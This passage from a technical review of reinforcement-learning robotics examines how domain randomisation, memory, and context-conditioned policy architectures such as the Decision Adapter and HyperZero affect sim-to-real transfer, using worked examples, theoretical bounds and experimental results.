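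Ranges that are too narrow may exclude the real system, but if they are too wide, a policy that must work on both ice and rubber may walk cautiously even on an ordinary floor. Overly wide ranges also make learning harder, and the agent practises less near the conditions it will meet. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) adds that implausible combinations of parameters can teach a policy to ignore differences that matter. It recommends measuring the important dynamics as accurately as is practical and randomising over the remaining uncertainty.

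The most systematic evidence comes from Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*. They trained three algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks. PPO learns only from fresh experience, SAC reuses stored experience, and TD-MPC2 learns a model of the dynamics and plans with it. They trained each algorithm without randomisation and at four levels of randomisation. The numbers below are multipliers of each parameter's normal value.

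| Level | Mass | Damping | Actuator strength | Friction | Length of body parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.50 | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.95–1.05 |
| Moderate | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–1.70 | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–1.40 | 0.90–1.10 |
| Broad | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–2.00 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–1.50 | 0.85–1.15 |
| Extensive | 0.50–1.80 | 0.30–3.00 | 0.50–1.60 | 0.30–2.00 | 0.80–1.20 |

The policies were tested on two fixed sets of 15 contexts, with ten episodes per context. The first set used the same ranges as the narrow level. The second, called "shifted", took every parameter from outside the narrow ranges but inside the broad ones. For mass, this meant 0.70 to 0.85 or 1.15 to 1.30 times normal.

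Randomisation could help all three algorithms, and no algorithm consistently benefited more than the others. Wider randomisation was often no better than narrower. On the first test set, narrow randomisation often beat no randomisation, but widening the ranges further could reduce the gain. On the shifted set, the broad and extensive levels covered every test context but did not consistently beat the narrower levels. In one task, spinning a hinged object with a simulated finger, policies trained with narrow randomisation did well on the shifted set even though all of its contexts lay outside their training ranges.

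The sizes of the ranges may explain this result. If the five parameters vary independently, only about one extensive training context in 600 has all five inside the narrow ranges, so a policy with extensive training gets very little practice in the conditions of the first test set. *Physical AI* (2026) makes the general point that a range that includes the true value is of little use if training almost never samples near it.

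SAC and TD-MPC2 generally needed fewer simulated steps than PPO, but PPO often produced a good policy in less wall-clock time because it ran 2,048 simulations in parallel. SAC and TD-MPC2 used their standard setups, which run one simulation at a time, so the comparison is between common configurations and does not show how fast each algorithm could be.

The transfer results come from the best of each algorithm's training runs, so they do not show how well a typical run would transfer. All the tests were in simulation. Still, 18 tasks are enough to reject the rule that wider ranges are always better. Akkaya and colleagues may have got more from wide ranges because theirs grew gradually and because their policy had an LSTM memory. Hamed and colleagues used fixed ranges and standard versions of the algorithms, which have no recurrent memory. The two studies also differ in task and computing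 power, so comparing them does not show how much each factor contributed.

### What memory adds

A memoryless policy can only be robust, meaning that it works tolerably in every context, while a history-based policy can also adapt to the current one.

Fujinami and colleagues give a small example. A number $x$ should stay near zero, and at each step it changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t$$

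where $u_t$ is the control and $a$ is either 1.1 or −1.1. Left alone, $x$ grows by 10 per cent a step in both cases, but in the second it also changes sign each time. Consider a memoryless linear controller, $u_t = k x_t$. It gives $x_{t+1} = (a + k)x_t$, so $x$ shrinks only if $a + k$ lies between −1 and 1. For $a = 1.1$, this requires $k$ to be between −2.1 and −0.1. For $a = -1.1$, $k$ must be between 0.1 and 2.1. No value satisfies both conditions.

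One step of memory is enough to solve the problem. The controller $u_t = -0.21\,x_{t-1}$ works because two uncontrolled steps multiply $x$ by $a^2 = 1.21$ whatever the sign of $a$. Starting from 1, with no earlier value in memory, the sequences are:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 1.1$ | 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| $a = -1.1$ | 1 | −1.1 | 1.0 | −0.87 | 0.75 |

This controller uses its memory to obtain a quantity that behaves alike in both systems, without identifying which system it is controlling. In a more realistic example, Fujinami and colleagues trained controllers for an inverted pendulum whose mass and length each ranged from 0.5 to 5. Across ten sampled pendulums, the cost began to fall substantially only when the controller could use the last five states.

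If the sign of the control's effect is unknown, as in $x_{t+1} = x_t + b u_t$ with $b$ equal to 1.1 or −1.1, no linear controller can stabilise both systems, however long its memory. This sign change is the simplest form of actuator inversion. A nonlinear policy can apply a small input, observe which way $x$ moves, and choose the sign of its next input accordingly. Neural networks with memory can represent this strategy, but training does not always find it.

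The results of Peng and colleagues suggest that the kind of memory matters, and that adding past states to the input may not be enough. On the real arm, adding the last eight states and actions to the input raised success by only three percentage points over the memoryless policy, while the LSTM raised it by 22. The three policies' success rates were much closer in simulation. The real-arm differences are uncertain because each policy had only 12 to 28 trials.

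The LSTM policy also had indirect help during training from a second network, which estimated how good each action was and received the true physical parameters. The policy never received these parameters, so it didn't need them on the real arm. Another option is to build a separate estimator that infers the context and passes it to the policy. In *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that policies of this kind beat plain domain randomisation both in simulation and on a real arm.

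### How much a randomised policy can lose

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, worked out how far a policy trained this way can fall short in the real environment. They treat the simulator as a set of $M$ possible environments and assume that the real one, $c^*$, is among them. The sim-to-real gap is the return that a policy loses by not being the best one for $c^*$:

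$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} G(\pi', c^*) - G(\pi, c^*)$$

Here $G$ is the undiscounted return over an episode of $H$ steps. The reward per step is at most 1, so the gap cannot exceed $H$. The theory applies to an ideal version of domain randomisation, which samples the environments uniformly and finds the history-based policy with the highest average return across them.

The analysis also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other within $D$ steps on average. A robot that falls and cannot get up violates this condition. The condition is necessary because without it, a single early mistake can leave the agent unable to recover for the rest of the episode, and the gap can grow in proportion to $H$.

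Under these assumptions, the gap is at most of the order of

$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}$$

Apart from the logarithm, the bound grows with $\sqrt{H}$, so making an episode four times as long only doubles the bound, and the possible loss per step halves. The bound is tighter if, for every pair of environments, the next-state probabilities differ by at least some amount $\delta$ for at least one state and action. The gap then grows only with powers of $\log H$, because the agent can identify its environment early and act optimally from then on. This tighter bound contains a factor of $1/\delta^4$, so it becomes very loose when environments are hard to tell apart.

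Both results depend on memory. Chen and colleagues point out that a policy without it cannot identify the environment, so in the worst case its loss grows in proportion to the length of the episode. In the earlier example with two actions that swap their effects, the memoryless agent lost 4.5 points on average at every choice, while the agent with memory lost 4.5 points once. Memory cannot remove the loss entirely, because for any history-based policy there is some set of environments in which the gap is at least of the order of $\sqrt{DMH}$.

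The proof by Chen and colleagues also shows that a low average loss gives only a weak guarantee for the real environment. They first construct a policy that loses at most $C$ in each of the $M$ environments. The domain-randomised policy has the best average, so its average loss is also at most $C$. But all of its loss could fall in the real environment, so the proof guarantees only that the loss there is at most $M \times C$. With 20 environments and an average loss of 1, the real loss could be as high as 20.

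These bounds describe how losses grow but are too loose to predict a score. For $M = 20$ and $D = 10$, and leaving out an unspecified constant, the general bound falls below the maximum possible loss only when an episode exceeds about 16 million steps. Peng and colleagues used training episodes of 100 steps. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* also criticises how quickly the bounds grow with the number of candidate simulators, and attributes this growth partly to ignoring data from the real system.

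Real parameters such as friction vary continuously, so there are infinitely many possible environments. Chen and colleagues extend the $\sqrt{H}$ result to this case by assuming that environments close to the real one give the policy similar returns. The main term of the bound is then inversely proportional to the probability of sampling one of these nearby environments. Doubling the width of five independent, uniform ranges divides that probability by 32, which makes the main term 32 times as large. A larger upper bound does not prove that performance will fall, but it is consistent with what Hamed and colleagues observed.

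The theory assumes that training finds the best policy, which practical robot training may not do, and it covers only finite sets of actions, whereas a motor command can usually take any value in a range. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) notes that all known bounds on the gap are restricted to finite sets of actions. Fujinami and colleagues address both limitations, but only for linear systems, and they study training instead of the gap. They prove that gradient-based training reaches the best linear controller of a given memory length if the sampled systems are similar enough and the initial controller already stabilises all of them. In their proof, a longer memory requires the systems to be more alike. They acknowledge that this conflicts with their examples, in which a longer memory lets one controller handle systems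 that differ more.

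## Checking whether one policy can serve every condition

A memoryless policy trained by domain randomisation can do well in every context only if a suitable policy exists. Benad and colleagues define this condition in terms of regret, which is the return a policy loses in a context by not being the best policy for it. They divide the loss by the environment's range of returns, $J_{\text{hi}} - J_{\text{lo}}$:

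$$R_c(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi'} G(\pi', c) - G(\pi, c)}{J_{\text{hi}} - J_{\text{lo}}}$$

A set of contexts is non-overlapping if there is some $\varepsilon > 0$ such that every memoryless policy has regret of at least $\varepsilon$ in at least one context. Otherwise the contexts are overlapping. Suppose specialists score 0.95 in each of two contexts, and every memoryless policy scores 0.50 or less in at least one. The contexts are then non-overlapping, with $\varepsilon = 0.45$.

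The definition covers only memoryless policies. A single network that receives the context or has a memory of the episode so far may still handle non-overlapping contexts.

The definition, taken literally, makes almost any realistic set of contexts non-overlapping, because the best gait for a 1 kg load is rarely exactly the best for 2 kg, and any positive $\varepsilon$ is enough. Benad and colleagues call the definition conceptual, and label their benchmark tasks by how well strong context-unaware agents perform and whether the contexts require incompatible control. The worst-case regret of the best memoryless policy is the useful quantity for a designer, because it distinguishes a regret of 0.01, which rarely matters, from one of 0.45, which does.

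For a conflict between contexts to rule out a single policy, it also has to occur in states that the policy visits. Benjamins and colleagues prove that if two contexts have no optimal policy in common, they require different actions in at least one state. But they add that when the observations reveal the context, a single policy can be optimal in both by never reaching such a state.

### An unknown gain and an unknown sign

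A one-step problem shows how much the type of context matters. The state is a number $x$, the agent chooses an action $a$, and the next state is $x + ba$, where the gain $b$ is the hidden context. The penalty is the square of the next state. Doing nothing gives a penalty of $x^2$, while an agent that knows $b$ can choose $a = -x/b$ and reduce the penalty to zero.

An agent that does not know $b$ might use a linear rule, $a = -kx$. Its average cost is

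$$x^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[(1 - bk)^2\right] = x^2\left(1 - 2k\,\mathbb{E}[b] + k^2\,\mathbb{E}[b^2]\right)$$

which is lowest at $k = \mathbb{E}[b]/\mathbb{E}[b^2]$. If $b$ is uniform between 0.5 and 1.5, then $\mathbb{E}[b] = 1$ and $\mathbb{E}[b^2] = 13/12$. The best rule is $a = -0.923x$, which leaves 1/13, or about 7.7 per cent, of the cost of doing nothing.

In the worst case, $b = 0.5$, this rule leaves 29 per cent of the cost. Setting $k = 1$ reduces the worst case to 25 per cent and raises the average only to 8.3 per cent. If the agent can act repeatedly, $k = 1$ at least halves the distance from zero at every step, so after three steps at most 1.6 per cent of the original cost remains. In a long episode, this single memoryless rule is therefore nearly as good as knowing the gain.

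Now let $b$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Any action $a$ gives an average cost of

$$\frac{(x + a)^2 + (x - a)^2}{2} = x^2 + a^2$$

so the best action is to do nothing, and the full cost remains. This holds for every rule that depends only on $x$, including nonlinear and random ones.

Overlap can also fall anywhere between these two cases. The following ranges all have a mean gain of 1. The last column gives the lowest worst-case cost that a linear rule can achieve after one step.

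| Range of $b$ | Best $k$ for the worst case | Share of cost left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.1 to 1.9 | 1 | 81% |
| −0.5 to 2.5 | 0 | 100% |

Domain randomisation minimises the average cost, so with uniform sampling it would choose $k = 0.57$ for the last range rather than $k = 0$. The average cost would then be 43 per cent of the cost of doing nothing, but the cost at $b = -0.5$ would be 165 per cent.

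### Acting on a guess of the sign

Suppose the agent guesses whether $b$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and is wrong with probability $p$. If it acts fully on the guess, it reaches zero when the guess is right and doubles its distance from zero when the guess is wrong. Doubling the distance quadruples its square, so the average squared distance is $4p$ times what it would be if the agent did nothing. Doing nothing is therefore better once $p$ exceeds 1/4.

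The agent can hedge by moving only a fraction $k$ of the distance. Its relative cost is then

$$(1-p)(1-k)^2 + p(1+k)^2 = 1 - 2k(1-2p) + k^2$$

which is lowest at $k = 1 - 2p$, where it equals $4p(1-p)$.

| Chance of a wrong sign, $p$ | Cost of acting fully | Cost of hedging optimally |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Hedging helps little when the agent's guess is reliable, and the agent has to know how reliable that guess is. Errors in the size of a gain do much less harm than errors in its sign. An agent that takes the gain to be 1.1 when it is 1.0 still removes more than 99 per cent of the cost. Benad and colleagues describe the same trade-off in their benchmark. Reversed motors are easy to detect from the agent's recent experience, but a mistake about them makes the agent do the opposite of what it should. A small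 change in mass is harder to detect, but a mistake about it does less harm.

An agent with memory can do better by testing the sign first. From $x = 1$, it applies $a = 0.1$. The next state is 1.1 if the sign is positive and 0.9 if it is negative, so the agent can then choose an action that brings $x$ exactly to zero. The average cost of the test step is 1.01, compared with 1.00 for doing nothing. Without noise, any single nonzero action reveals the sign, so in a long episode the unknown sign adds almost no cost beyond the first step.

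Noise makes the test less reliable. If normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 disturbs each step, a test action of 0.1 gives the wrong sign about 16 per cent of the time, and a test action of 0.2 does so about 2 per cent of the time. A larger test action is more informative but also moves the system further. Control engineers call the problem of acting well while also learning about the system dual control. Fujinami and colleagues note that this problem is generally intractable when the policy can use the history in any way.

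### Why memoryless domain randomisation fails under actuator inversion

Benad and colleagues prove a lemma that extends the sign example to whole episodes. Let the context $c$ be $+1$ for normal motors and $-1$ for reversed ones, and let both be equally likely. For any memoryless policy $\pi$, let $-\pi$ be the policy that issues the opposite command in every state. The lemma has two conditions:

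1. **Symmetry.** Running $\pi$ with reversed motors gives the same return as running $-\pi$ with normal motors, so $G(\pi, -1) = G(-\pi, +1)$. This holds if the reward does not depend on the sign of the command itself.
2. **Limited progress.** With normal motors, a policy and its opposite cannot both do well. There is a number $\Delta$ such that $G(\pi, +1) + G(-\pi, +1) \le 2\Delta$ for every memoryless policy.

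Under these conditions, no memoryless policy can average more than $\Delta$ over the two modes. The proof has three steps. First, write out the average:

$$J_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[G(\pi, +1) + G(\pi, -1)\right]$$

Then use symmetry to replace the second term:

$$J_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[G(\pi, +1) + G(-\pi, +1)\right]$$

By the second condition, the sum in brackets is at most $2\Delta$, so the average is at most $\Delta$ for every memoryless policy, including the best one training could find.

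Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, and whenever a policy reaches the goal, the opposite policy moves away from it. Then $\Delta = 0.5$. The specialist for each mode scores 1 in that mode, but a single memoryless policy averages at most 0.5 across the two modes. Its score in the worse mode cannot exceed its average, so its worst-case regret is at least 0.5 and the contexts are non-overlapping.

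The proof is short because most of the result follows directly from the second condition. Benad and colleagues present it as a sufficient condition for failure and argue that it suits goal-reaching tasks, but they do not prove that it holds for each task in their benchmark.

The condition can fail if the state serves as a kind of memory. In the earlier system with $b = \pm 1$, if every episode starts at $x = 1$, a memoryless policy can choose $a = 0.1$ there, which leads to 1.1 or 0.9 depending on the sign of $b$. It can then choose $a = -1.1$ at 1.1 and $a = 0.9$ at 0.9, reaching zero in two steps in both modes. This trick no longer works if episodes start at random positions, because an agent at 1.1 might have started there.

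The lemma also does not establish what history-based policies can achieve, which Benad and colleagues investigate by experiment. It assumes that the modes are equally common. If normal motors are much more common, a policy that works only with them can still perform well on average.

### How the loss depends on the distance between contexts

Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies*, prove a related result for more than two contexts. An agent has to enter a circle whose position depends on the context, and the episode ends with a reward of 1 when it does. An agent that does not know the context has to visit the circles one after another. For some sets of $N$ widely separated circles, with at least $d$ steps between any two centres, its average discounted return from a starting point in the middle is at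 most a fraction

$$\frac{1}{N} \cdot \frac{1 - \gamma^{Nd}}{1 - \gamma^{d}}$$

of what a context-aware agent can achieve. With four circles, $d = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the fraction is 39 per cent, and it approaches 25 per cent as the circles move further apart.

If the circles all overlap in one region, the agent can go straight there. It then gets at least a fraction $\gamma^{\tau}$ of the best return, where $\tau$ is the number of steps needed to cross a circle's radius. For $\tau = 5$, this fraction is 95 per cent, however many circles there are.

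In this problem the goals differ but the dynamics stay the same. Beukman and colleagues connect it to changed dynamics by letting the context rotate the effect of every action while the goal stays fixed. From the agent's frame of reference, its movements are normal and the goal has rotated. For an agent moving in two dimensions, reversed motors correspond to a half-turn. The match is exact only if the agent tracks its position by adding up its own commands, because an agent that observes its true position may also notice that it has moved the wrong way.

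### When a continuous parameter reverses the required action

A conflict between contexts does not require a switch such as a motor's direction, as the benchmark's ODE task showed. There $\dot{x} = c_1 a + c_2 a^2$, so an action lowers $x$ only if

$$a\,(c_1 + c_2 a) < 0$$

If $c_2$ is positive, the actions that work lie between 0 and $-c_1/c_2$. The table shows what happens as $c_1$ decreases while $c_2$ stays at 4.

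| $c_1$ | Actions that lower $x$ |
|---|---|
| 2 | Between −0.5 and 0 |
| 0.4 | Between −0.1 and 0 |
| 0 | None |
| −0.4 | Between 0 and 0.1 |
| −2 | Between 0 and 0.5 |

No action works for both $c_1 = 2$ and $c_1 = -2$.

Conditions with opposite signs of $c_1$ do not always require different actions. If $c_2 = -4$, any action with magnitude above 0.5 lowers $x$ for both $c_1 = 2$ and $c_1 = -2$. The two conditions then conflict when $x$ is negative and the agent has to raise it.

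Reversing the signs of both coefficients produces a conflict on both sides of $x = 0$, because every action then has the opposite effect. Let $c_1 = 2t$ and $c_2 = 4t$, and let $t$ decrease smoothly from 1 to −1. While $t$ is positive, lowering $x$ requires an action between −0.5 and 0. Once $t$ is negative, every action in that range raises $x$. A smooth change in the dynamics can therefore require an abrupt change in behaviour. Close to $t = 0$ the wrong action does little damage, because $x$ hardly moves, so the serious conflicts are between positive and negative values of $t$ further from zero.

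Beukman and colleagues tested a version with a single coefficient, $\dot{x} = c_1 a$. They trained an agent with $c_1$ set to 1 and 5, without giving it the value, then tested it from 0 to 10. It did only slightly worse than an agent that received $c_1$ as an extra input. When they trained on −5, −1, 1 and 5 and tested from −10 to 10, the agent without the coefficient failed completely. The coefficient was continuous in both experiments, but only the second range crossed zero.

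### A cross-evaluation test

Most simulated robots are too complicated for this kind of algebra, and even linear systems have no general shortcut. Fujinami and colleagues point out that for three or more linear systems, the length of memory that a linear controller needs to stabilise all of them is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can work it out in every case. A designer can instead estimate the overlap by experiment:

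1. Choose a few contexts that include every mode and the extremes of each continuous parameter.
2. Train a specialist memoryless policy in each context, with several random seeds.
3. Run every specialist in every context.
4. Train one memoryless policy across all the contexts, and run it in each.
5. In each context, subtract the single policy's score from the best score that any policy achieved there. The largest difference is an estimate of the single policy's worst-case regret.

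The invented scores below are for a robot with two possible loads and two motor directions.

| Policy | Light, normal | Heavy, normal | Light, reversed | Heavy, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, normal specialist | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Heavy, normal specialist | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Light, reversed specialist | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Heavy, reversed specialist | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
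| Single memoryless policy | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

The single policy's largest loss is 0.51, with a heavy load and normal motors. The specialists transfer well between loads but not between motor directions. An agent that could detect the motor direction and switch between the two light-load specialists would lose at most 0.07 in any context, so identifying the load is much less important than identifying the direction.

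Specialists can transfer poorly between contexts even when those contexts overlap. In the problem with circular goals, each specialist takes the shortest route into its own circle and may miss the area that all the circles share. A single policy trained on every context can learn to go to that area. If it scores close to the specialist in each context tested, this shows directly that one policy is enough for those contexts.

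A low score for the single policy is weaker evidence, because the policy may need more training. In Beukman and colleagues' CartPole experiments with different pole lengths, the agent that did not receive the length eventually generalised about as well as the context-aware agents. But it needed more than 600,000 steps to reach an average reward of 400 out of 500, while most of the context-aware agents needed fewer than 100,000. Training the single policy for longer therefore helps, as does training another policy that also receives the true context. If only the policy with the context succeeds, the missing context is the likely cause of the low score. If both fail, the problem may lie in the training.

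The test is worth running even when every parameter is an ordinary physical quantity. Beukman and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with masses of 5, 35 and 75, where 5 is the default, and tested it with masses from 0.5 to 100. Without the mass as an input, the policy could not perform well with both light and heavy bodies, even though no condition reversed the robot's motors. The starting positions and noise in the test should also match those expected in use, because with a fixed starting position, a memoryless policy can identify the mode from its position after the first action.

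## Conditioning the policy on known physical parameters

When no single memoryless policy is good enough in every context, the most direct remedy is to give the policy the context as an input. This is possible when someone can measure or set the physical parameters. For example, an operator can weigh a robot's load before it sets off, and a technician who fits a longer arm knows its length.

*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) points out that adding a fully observed context to the state turns a contextual MDP into a standard MDP, so any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm applies. The way the policy network combines the context with the state still affects how quickly it learns and how well it handles new contexts.

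### Concatenation, gating and generated weights

Concatenation, the most common method, joins the state and the context into one list of inputs. In CartPole, for example, four state variables and five physical parameters make nine inputs. The first layer of the network then computes

$$W_s s + W_c c + b_0$$

where $W_s$, $W_c$ and $b_0$ are learned. The context shifts the input to each unit by an amount that does not depend on the state. Any interaction between the two has to come from the nonlinear steps that follow.

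This can matter when the context reverses the required action. In the earlier one-step problem, the next state is $x + ba$ with $b = \pm 1$, and the best action is the product $-bx$. For $x$ between −1 and 1, a network with two hidden units can reproduce this product exactly, because in that range

$$-bx = 1 - |x + b|$$

At $x = 3$ and $b = -1$, however, the right-hand side gives −1 instead of the correct action, 3, so $x$ moves from 3 to 4 instead of to 0. Training might find a different solution, but a network of this type can only approximate a product, and the approximation may fail outside the range the network was trained on. Benad and colleagues prove a formal version of this limit.

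Gating multiplies the two instead. One network, $\phi$, turns the state into a list of features, and another, $g$, turns the context into a list of the same length. The policy multiplies the lists entry by entry and passes the result to a final network $f$:

$$a = f(\phi(s) \odot g(c))$$

With $\phi(x) = -x$ and $g(b) = b$, this gives the correct action for every $x$. Benjamins and colleagues introduced this design, cGate, in the first version of their paper but left it out of the revised version.

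The most flexible option is a hypernetwork that generates the weights of one or more policy layers from the context. A gate can only scale each feature, whereas generated weights can also mix features differently for each context.

### When visible context helps

Benjamins and colleagues tested concatenation on several CARL environments. Some agents received every adjustable parameter, some only the parameter that varied, and the rest none.

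The context clearly helped on Walker, a simulated two-legged body, when the viscosity of its surroundings ranged from 1 to 2.5 times the default. Agents given the context learned faster and more reliably, and reached higher returns. But in 200 test contexts, only the agents given viscosity alone avoided a large drop in performance. Including the parameters that stayed constant apparently did some harm, although the other environments showed no clear pattern in how many parameters to include.

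On Pendulum, with rods 1 to 2.2 times the normal length, the context made no meaningful difference to the average return. Agents with the context did better than agents without it at some new lengths and far worse at others. When the agents received all the parameters, several training runs never produced a useful policy.

The benefit also depended on which parameters varied together. On CartPole, the context helped when the pole length and the time between actions both varied, especially when that time was long. When gravity and pole length varied together, agents without the context did much better. Benjamins and colleagues suspect that the two effects cancel out. Pendulum's equations partly support this, because gravity $g$ and length $l$ affect the free swing only through the ratio $g/l$. Doubling both leaves the free swing unchanged but cuts the motor's effect to a quarter.

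Agents got some benefit from seeing the context in most CARL environments. But whether or not they saw it, they did not cope reliably with new combinations of familiar values or with values outside the training range. Benjamins and colleagues concluded that concatenation may not be the best way to supply the context.

### The Decision Adapter

Beukman and colleagues proposed the Decision Adapter as an alternative. An adapter is a small network inserted between two layers of a larger one, with as many outputs as inputs. Language-model researchers usually train a separate adapter for each task, so they have none for a new task. In the Decision Adapter, a hypernetwork generates the adapter's weights from the context, so it can produce an adapter for a mass or pole length not seen in training.

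The standard version chooses an action in five steps:

1. The first part of the policy network turns the state into 256 features, $x$.
2. The hypernetwork $H$ takes the context and outputs the adapter's weights, $\theta = H(c)$.
3. The adapter compresses the 256 features to 32 and expands them to 256 again, giving $A(x \mid \theta)$.
4. The network adds this result to the original features, so $x$ becomes $x + A(x \mid \theta)$.
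5. The final layer turns the new features into an action.

The narrow middle layer keeps the adapter small. The adapter has $2 \times 256 \times 32 = 16{,}384$ weights, plus a few hundred offsets, while a single full layer would have 65,536 weights. The hypernetwork generates the adapter's weights in chunks, so it needs only about 16,000 trainable parameters of its own. A version that generated all the weights at once had about 1.7 million trainable parameters and performed slightly worse.

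Training needs no special procedure. The training error passes back through the generated weights to the hypernetwork, which learns at the same time as the shared layers. Beukman and colleagues used SAC, which trains a policy together with a critic, a network that estimates the return of each action. The critic has its own adapter just before its last layer. Before training, the designer divides each context value by the largest one in the training set.

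The Decision Adapter can also reproduce cGate. If the adapter is a single layer that multiplies each feature by the matching entry of $g(c) - 1$, then adding the original features gives

$$x + (g(c) - 1) \odot x = g(c) \odot x$$

Beukman and colleagues compared the Decision Adapter with concatenation, cGate and FLAP, a method that generates only the policy's final linear layer from the context. They gave all the methods roughly the same number of trainable parameters and trained each one 16 times.

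The first test was the ODE task with one coefficient, which could be positive or negative. The agent without the context had failed completely on this task. After 300,000 training steps, the Decision Adapter averaged about 190 out of 200. Concatenation, cGate and FLAP did reasonably well but scored lower.

The second test added the $a^2$ term, with 16 pairs of coefficients for training and 441 for testing. The Decision Adapter's average fell to about 160 but was still the highest, followed by concatenation. cGate and FLAP scored almost perfectly on the training pairs but poorly on new ones. The Decision Adapter's advantage over concatenation was largest far outside the training range, which ended at 5. It scored 50 to 150 points more than concatenation when one coefficient was between 8 and 10 in magnitude.

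In further tests on the ODE task, an adapter of the same size that took the context as an ordinary input, without a hypernetwork, did much worse. Placing the adapter at the very start or end of the policy also hurt performance, but removing the addition in step 4 made little difference. The main drawback of the Decision Adapter is that it takes longer to train than the other methods for the same number of steps.

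In CartPole with varying pole lengths, concatenation, cGate and the hypernetwork-based Decision Adapter all scored close to the maximum. A hypernetwork may therefore offer no benefit when the policy is given a few relevant, accurate parameters.

### Irrelevant context variables

A designer who does not know which measurements affect the dynamics may include irrelevant ones in the context. Beukman and colleagues tested this situation on CartPole by adding up to 100 dummy variables to the context, each set to 1 throughout training and 0 at test. A sensor reading that stays constant in the laboratory but changes in the field would have a similar effect.

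One dummy made little difference. With more, the scores of concatenation and cGate dropped sharply, while the Decision Adapter's stayed fairly stable. The Decision Adapter with 100 dummies still did much better than concatenation with 20. The pattern was similar on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot.

Concatenation is vulnerable because dummy inputs that always equal 1 during training act as a constant offset. If 100 of them each feed into a unit with a weight of 0.05, they add 5 to that unit's input. The rest of the network adjusts to this offset, which then disappears at test time.

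It is less clear why the Decision Adapter copes with dummy variables. Beukman and colleagues stress the value of keeping the context separate from the state, but cGate does this too and was not robust. The addition in step 4 might help, since it preserves a route from state to action that bypasses the context. However, Beukman and colleagues did not include dummy variables when they tested the adapter without that step.

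The harm was much smaller when the dummies had the same distribution in training and test. When they varied randomly around 1, all the methods did about as well as without them. When they varied around 0, 100 dummies still badly hurt concatenation and cGate on CartPole, and some runs of the Decision Adapter also failed. Leaving out a parameter that never varies in training is therefore safer with any architecture.

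### Generating a whole policy from solved tasks

*Hypernetworks for Zero-shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Morissette and colleagues, 2022) introduces HyperZero, which uses a hypernetwork to generate the entire policy. The method separates learning to act from learning how the best behaviour depends on the context.

In the first stage, TD3, a standard algorithm, trains a specialist agent in each training context for a million steps. Each specialist then runs for ten recorded episodes, which contain its states $s$, actions $a^*$, rewards $r$, next states $s'$ and its estimate $q^*$ of the return from each action.

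In the second stage, the hypernetwork takes the context and outputs the weights of a policy $\hat{\pi}$ and a value function $\hat{Q}$, which estimates returns. Training adjusts the hypernetwork to minimise the average of

$$\left(\hat{\pi}(s) - a^*\right)^2 + \left(\hat{Q}(s, a^*) - q^*\right)^2 + \left(r + \gamma \hat{Q}(s', \hat{\pi}(s')) - q^*\right)^2$$

The first two terms train the generated networks to imitate the specialist's actions and return estimates. The third trains each return estimate to match the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, as should hold for the true returns. The hypernetwork can then output a complete policy for a new context without any training in that context.

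Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues tested HyperZero on Cheetah, Walker and a finger that spins an object. They varied the length of the torso or finger, the desired speed, or both, and held out a random 15 per cent of the settings for testing. HyperZero outperformed every alternative on all three robots, and in many cases nearly matched specialist policies trained on the test settings. The alternatives included meta-learned policies fine-tuned on good trajectories from the test setting.

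One alternative to HyperZero concatenated the context with the state but used the same recordings and the same three training terms. It did worse than HyperZero, which suggests that generating the weights helped. But the two networks did not have the same number of trainable parameters. HyperZero calculates each policy weight from 256 numbers, using a separate set of 256 parameters for each weight, so it is much larger than the concatenating network. Beukman and colleagues matched the number of parameters, so their comparison is better evidence for generated weights.

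Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, using Cheetah and Walker with varying speeds. Generating a value function alongside the policy and including the third training term each improved the results slightly.

HyperZero's tests mostly measured interpolation. Cheetah's torso lengths ran from 0.3 to 0.7 in steps of 0.01, so almost every held-out length was within 0.01 of one used in training. The method also requires a lot of training, with about 35 specialists at a million steps each for Cheetah's torso lengths alone, compared with 300,000 steps in total for the Decision Adapter on the simpler ODE task. HyperZero therefore makes most sense when good specialists already exist.

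### Estimating nearby contexts from derivatives

Training in even a few contexts can be impractical, for example when each one requires a different physical robot. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) introduces context sample enhancement (CSE), which trains an agent in a single context and uses the equations of motion to estimate what would have happened in nearby ones.

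Let $c_0$ be the training context, and let $T$ be the function that gives the next state. The agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives at $s'$. If the context had been $c_0 + \Delta c$, the next state and reward would have been approximately

$$\bar{s}' = s' + \frac{\partial T}{\partial c}\Delta c$$

$$\bar{r} = r + \frac{\partial R}{\partial c}\Delta c + \frac{\partial R}{\partial s'}\frac{\partial T}{\partial c}\Delta c$$

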